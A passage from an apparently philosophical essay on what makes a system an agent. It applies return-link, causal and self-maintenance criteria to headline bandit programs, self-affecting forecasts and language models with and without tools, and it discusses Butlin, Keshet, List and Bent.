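The program has a relevance link if, for example, people on phones prefer short headlines. Whether it also has a return link depends on what we count as an observation. By the definition used so far, a click is an observation because it reaches the program as input. The choice of headline affects clicks, so the program has a return link. If we counted only the descriptions of visitors as observations, it would have no return link.

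Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, denies that programs for bandit problems are generally agents. Dretske's theory is that agents learn to respond to what their internal states indicate, and Butlin argues that this counts too many things as agents. AlexNet, an image classifier, learned to assign pictures to 1,000 categories through supervised learning, in which it received the correct label after each attempt. It came to respond to pictures of pandas because certain internal states correlated with pandas. This meets Dretske's condition, but AlexNet doesn't seem to pursue any goal.

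Butlin therefore also requires that the learning be sensitive to how outputs affect later inputs, and that it promote good results over a whole series of interactions. A program that learned to play Atari games meets this requirement because its learning method passes credit for a reward back to the moves that led to it. This matters because a move that scores nothing may be the only way to reach a position where high scores are possible. In a bandit problem, Butlin says, the state of the environment doesn't change, so there are no such effects to exploit.

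This seems hasty, because a program can show a headline to find out how good it is. Suppose 50 per cent of visitors click on headline A. Headline B is new, and its click rate is equally likely to be 80 per cent or 10 per cent. Its expected rate is 45 per cent, so A is the better choice for a single visitor.

If ten visitors are coming, however, the program should try B first. After a click, B is probably a hit, its expected rate rises to about 72 per cent, and the program can stay with it. After no click, the rate falls to about 23 per cent, and the program can go back to A. Each of the nine later visitors then clicks with probability

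0.45 × 0.72 + 0.55 × 0.5 = 0.60,

so the expected total is 0.45 + 9 × 0.60, or 5.85 clicks, compared with 5 for showing A to everyone. The program accepts a slightly worse first choice because of what it will learn.

The program's new information came from an input, a click or its absence, that it received only because it had shown B. This is true even if, as Butlin could reply, only the program's information has changed and not the environment. Butlin's wording ("not generally agents") leaves room for such programs. It would still exclude a program that shows a random headline to every tenth visitor, because that program explores without choosing anything in order to learn from it.

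The real news site may not be a bandit problem. If misleading headlines annoy people, some will stop visiting, so the program influences who comes next, even though its designers assumed it wouldn't.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

Forecasts can have the same kind of unplanned influence. When a traffic app predicts a long delay on a bridge, some drivers take another route, so the delay is shorter than predicted. In 2020, Juan Perdomo and colleagues introduced the term "performative prediction" for a prediction that affects the outcome it is about.

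The worry is older than machine learning. According to *Performative Prediction* (2023), a history of the subject, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that any authoritative economic forecast would change economic activity and so invalidate itself. Three other scholars answered that a forecaster can in principle find a prediction that equals the outcome it causes, as long as outcomes vary continuously with predictions. Suppose the delay on the bridge would be 30 minutes without a forecast, and each minute of predicted delay takes half a minute off it. With a forecast of θ minutes, the delay is

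30 − θ/2.

A forecast of 30 produces a delay of 15, and a forecast of 15 produces a delay of 22.5. A forecast of 20 is correct because it produces a delay of 20.

A forecaster can find this number without knowing that its forecasts influence drivers. If it predicts the previous day's delay each time, its forecasts run 30, 15, 22.5, 18.75 and eventually settle at 20. This works only if drivers respond weakly enough. If the delay were 60 − 2θ, a forecast of 20 would still be correct, but a forecaster that started at 21 would then predict 18, 24, 12 and 36.

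*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that predictions can always be accurate by a statistical standard, however they influence events. It also shows that accurate predictions are often undesirable. A bank run is the classic example. If everyone believes a forecast that the bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it fails, but a forecast that it will survive would also be accurate if everyone believed it.

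Some predictions are made to prevent what they predict. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) separates the need for accuracy from the wish to influence an outcome, and gives the example of predicting a medical condition in time to prevent it. If doctors act on the warning and the patient stays well, the records make the warning look mistaken. A model later trained on those records may stop warning about similar patients.

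The traffic forecaster has a return link only because the company publishes its forecasts, which affect the delays the program later observes. If the company kept the forecasts private, the program would have the same parts and would produce the same numbers until its next round of training. So under a definition that requires only a return link, publishing the forecasts makes the forecaster an agent.

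Whether the forecaster uses its influence matters more than whether it has any. A forecaster that predicts today's delay will match yesterday's treats a change caused by its own forecast just like a change caused by roadworks. In the bank example, a forecaster that learns only from past outcomes will keep predicting failure or keep predicting survival, depending on where it started, because either prediction keeps coming true. A forecaster that took its influence into account could choose between the two predictions. Butlin similarly argues that even if AlexNet's outputs did affect its later inputs, its learning method would be insensitive to those effects. On this view, a forecaster isn't an agent just because its outputs happen to affect its later inputs.

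If we count its retraining as part of the system, a traffic forecaster seems to pass the causal test, but not because of the accidental link from its forecasts back to traffic. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) treats deploying a predictive model as an intervention that can change outcomes. Suppose drivers stop responding to forecasts, so that the delay is always 30 minutes. Retraining will move the forecast from 20 to 30, so the system changes its policy when its actions have different effects. But a forecaster whose predictions influenced nothing could pass in much the same way. If somebody changed how its predictions were scored, for example by punishing overestimates more than underestimates, retraining would make it predict lower numbers.

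### One language model in three settings

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. A program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Because its input and output are both text, the model satisfies reading 1, that observations and actions are signals of the same type. This doesn't settle whether the model has a relevance link or a return link.

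Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Australia, gets the answer "Canberra" and closes the window. The exchange has a relevance link, because the question determines whether "Canberra" is correct, but no return link, because no further input arrives. This assumes that the system includes the text so far. If the system is only the network, each token it produces becomes part of its next input, so it has a return link even within a short answer. *Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) compares the network to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and relies on notes and photographs he has left for himself.

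In a conversation, the model's answers affect what the user types next. If the model asks whether she means the capital today or in 1920, her reply is an observation the model caused. What counts as an action is less clear. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that language models have no strong distinction between action and communication when they only converse. We can often check what a person says against what she does, but with a model that only converses, we can only compare one piece of text with another.

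Tools give a model something to act on besides the conversation. The standard example in the philosophical debate is Smallville, a simulated town whose 25 characters each depend on a language model. At each time step, a program does the following for each character, according to Sorbonne Université:

1. It gathers the character's biography, goals, recent observations and relevant memories.
2. It puts them into a text and asks the model what the character should do next.
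3. It carries out the answer in the town.
4. It stores what the character then observes as a new memory.

In *Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini use the term "language agents" for systems that repeatedly query a model in pursuit of stated goals. In one such system, a character with the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party invited other characters and collected their suggestions. If her next action takes her to the café, her next observations come from the café, so the whole system's actions affect its later observations without depending on a human user.

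### What people now call an AI agent

Recent definitions of an AI agent, like older ones, differ on whether an agent's actions must affect what it later senses. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) restates Russell and Norvig's definition, then describes AI agents as software systems that contain at least one AI model, operate in an environment and take actions in it. This description does not require the system to observe the results of its actions. *OntoLogX* (2025), a study of cybersecurity logs, repeats Franklin and Graesser's requirement almost word for word.

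The return link is central in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), which distinguishes an agent from a workflow or a prompt by its loop of gathering context, taking action and observing the outcome. *ASTELD* (2026) instead emphasises independence, defining an autonomous AI agent as one that keeps persistent state, makes plans with several steps, uses external tools and can act without a person's approval at each step. The last condition is reasonable in a definition of autonomy, but not in a definition of agency. An employee who needs her manager's approval for every payment is just as much an agent as her colleagues, though she is less autonomous.

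Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, complains that AI researchers now use the word for such different systems that it is hard to compare their results. The paper proposes three minimum requirements:

- **Environmental impact:** the system can change its environment in a meaningful and lasting way that somebody can observe or measure.
- **Goal-directed behaviour:** it pursues objectives by planning and carrying out several steps, and adapts its goals to the environment.
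- **State awareness:** it keeps and updates some representation of its environment, which persists between interactions and influences its decisions.

Systems that meet all three conditions can be more or less agent-like in five respects, including autonomy and learning. Simple chatbots and image classifiers don't qualify. A language model with tools may qualify, depending on how its designers have set it up. A recommendation system may also qualify if it keeps track of its users and really pursues a goal, and some programs similar to the headline program would qualify on that basis.

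Bent does not require a return link. The impact has to be observable, but an outside observer is enough. A system could therefore qualify as an agent by planning and carrying out a series of changes it never saw, provided it kept its representation of the environment up to date in some other way. This result is sensible if the pilot who has lost her pictures remains an agent as long as she can keep track of where the aircraft should be.

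The requirement of environmental impact is harder to apply to chatbots. Bent says that simple ones typically have no meaningful impact, but an answer that persuades someone to stop taking her medicine has an obvious and perhaps lasting effect. Excluding effects that work through people would mean that a general who only gives orders has no impact either. If those effects do count, simple chatbots can fail only the other two requirements. Bent is also rather lenient with robot vacuum cleaners. He assesses one as having a low level of goal-directedness because it pursues a single cleaning objective, although the requirement was supposed to rule out fixed targets.

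### Whether a language model chooses anything

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that language models are not agents in the sense that moral responsibility requires:

1. Moral responsibility requires an agent that can commit itself to what it does.
2. Such an agent must have thoughts that are meaningful to the agent itself, and must be able to regard its actions as its own.
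3. Language models have neither.
4. Therefore they are not morally responsible for anything.

Keshet compares a person with a thermometer to explain what it means for thoughts to be meaningful to the agent itself. Someone who thinks there is a dog in the yard when there isn't has made a mistake, but a thermometer that shows 22 degrees in a cold room has only malfunctioned, because its reading is about the temperature only for the people who use it. Keshet holds that a model's sentences are about things only in this derived way. Keshet also argues that when a program picks a token at random according to the model's probabilities, the result is unpredictable, but nothing has weighed the alternatives or committed itself to one. Keshet extends the argument to models that write out their reasoning first, arguing that the reasoning is more tokens produced in the same way.

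Keshet is right that randomness isn't choice, but this can't show that a model never chooses, since the program can be set to take the most probable token every time, which removes the randomness. The argument therefore depends mainly on the claim about meaning. Keshet supports this claim partly by saying that models learn by predicting the next token in human text, and that sampling plays no role in training. This is no longer true of many models. As Barandiaran and Almendros explain, developers now also have models generate several lines of reasoning and reward the better ones, so a model's own outputs affect what it learns. Even if the whole argument succeeds, it is about responsibility, not agency. Frankfurt's spider may be an agent even though nobody blames it for anything.

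List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, defends the opposite view. List defines an intentional agent as one that acts towards goals on the basis of beliefs and desires, and argues that we have good explanatory reasons to regard many AI systems as such agents. If attributing beliefs and goals to a system is a good way, or perhaps the only way, to explain what it does, this is evidence that it has them, just as the success of explanations that mention gravity is evidence that gravity exists. List goes beyond Dennett by treating a successful explanation as evidence of agency rather than as what agency consists in.

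List responds to arguments like Keshet's that describing a system's mechanism doesn't rule out describing it in terms of goals. People consist of cells that understand nothing, and we still explain their votes by what they want. List also discusses the objection that language models are "stochastic parrots", which produce likely words without having beliefs. Training a system to predict words could give it internal states that work as beliefs, because an accurate picture of the world helps with prediction. List cites a 2023 study by Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark, who found individual units in language models that reliably encoded locations and times.

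List holds that a system controls its actions only if its goals and beliefs make the difference to what it does. Suppose a model with tools has the goal of booking the cheapest flight. If it would have booked a different flight had its goal been to arrive early, and would still have booked the cheapest one after small changes in wording, then the goal explains the booking better than a list of the network's internal numbers does. This can be tested, which is an advantage over asking whether the model's words mean anything to it.

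Imitation poses the most serious difficulty for List. Butlin describes a program that learns by supervised learning to copy what a goal-directed system does in every situation. Attributing the goal to the copy would explain its behaviour just as well, but Butlin denies that the copy is an agent, because the goal played a role only in producing the examples it learned from. Language models learned from text by people with goals, so they may be copies in this sense. List could reply that an internal state that represents a goal and affects the outcome plays a role in the model's behaviour now, wherever it came from. This reply is stronger if the model also copes with situations unlike any in its training, where it had no examples to copy.

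Butlin's view of language models depends on how they are trained. In 2022 Butlin argued that models trained only to predict text are not agents, because their outputs do not affect their inputs during training. According to Sorbonne Université, by 2024 Butlin considered basic chatbots borderline cases and accepted, with reservations, that chatbots fine-tuned by reinforcement learning are agents. Butlin also accepted the Smallville characters as agents, and was most confident about systems that evaluate each attempt and use the result in the next.

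### Five definitions, eight cases

In this table, "intentional action" means acting because of beliefs and desires, as in Davidson's account. If a verdict is disputable, its cell lists what the verdict depends on.

| | Textbook | Return link | Intentional action | Self-maintenance | Causal test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Oslo to Lima, no goal** | If both rooms are one environment | No | No | No | No |
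| **Oslo to Lima, matching** | If both rooms are one environment | No | No | No | If it can revise its rule |
| **Remote pilot** | Yes | Yes | Yes | If flying well is her own norm | Yes |
| **Headline program** | Yes | If clicks are observations | No | No | While it is learning |
| **Published forecaster** | Yes | Yes | No | No | If retraining is part of it |
| **Language model, one answer** | Yes | If the text so far is outside it | If it has beliefs and goals | No | If adapting to a prompt counts |
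| **Language model, conversation** | Yes | Yes | If it has beliefs and goals | No | If adapting to a prompt counts |
| **Language model, tools in a loop** | Yes | Yes | If it has beliefs and goals | No | If adapting to a prompt counts |

The self-maintenance definition is the only one that clearly excludes language models in all three settings. Barandiaran and Almendros, who apply it to ChatGPT, find that the system doesn't produce or sustain itself, and that its developers supply its norms. It also isn't the source of its actions, because it only responds to prompts. They concede that this last failure is partial. A model that can use tools and store notes changes the conditions under which it will next respond, so more of what happens comes from the system itself. But it still doesn't sustain itself or set its own norms.

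The causal test is harder to apply to language models. Kenton and colleagues generally don't count a policy as an agent once it has stopped changing, and a model's network usually stays the same while people use it. Yet if someone tells a capable model in a prompt that the commands for opening and closing a valve have been swapped, the model will swap the commands it gives. We could call this a new policy, or a single fixed policy that covers both arrangements. The same choice arises for a person who hears about the swap from a colleague, and hardly anyone would deny that she is an agent.

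The model's setting does affect how it can learn of the swap. When it answers a single question, someone else has to discover the swap and mention it in the prompt. In a loop with tools, the model can give the command to open the valve, read that it is closed, and try the other command.
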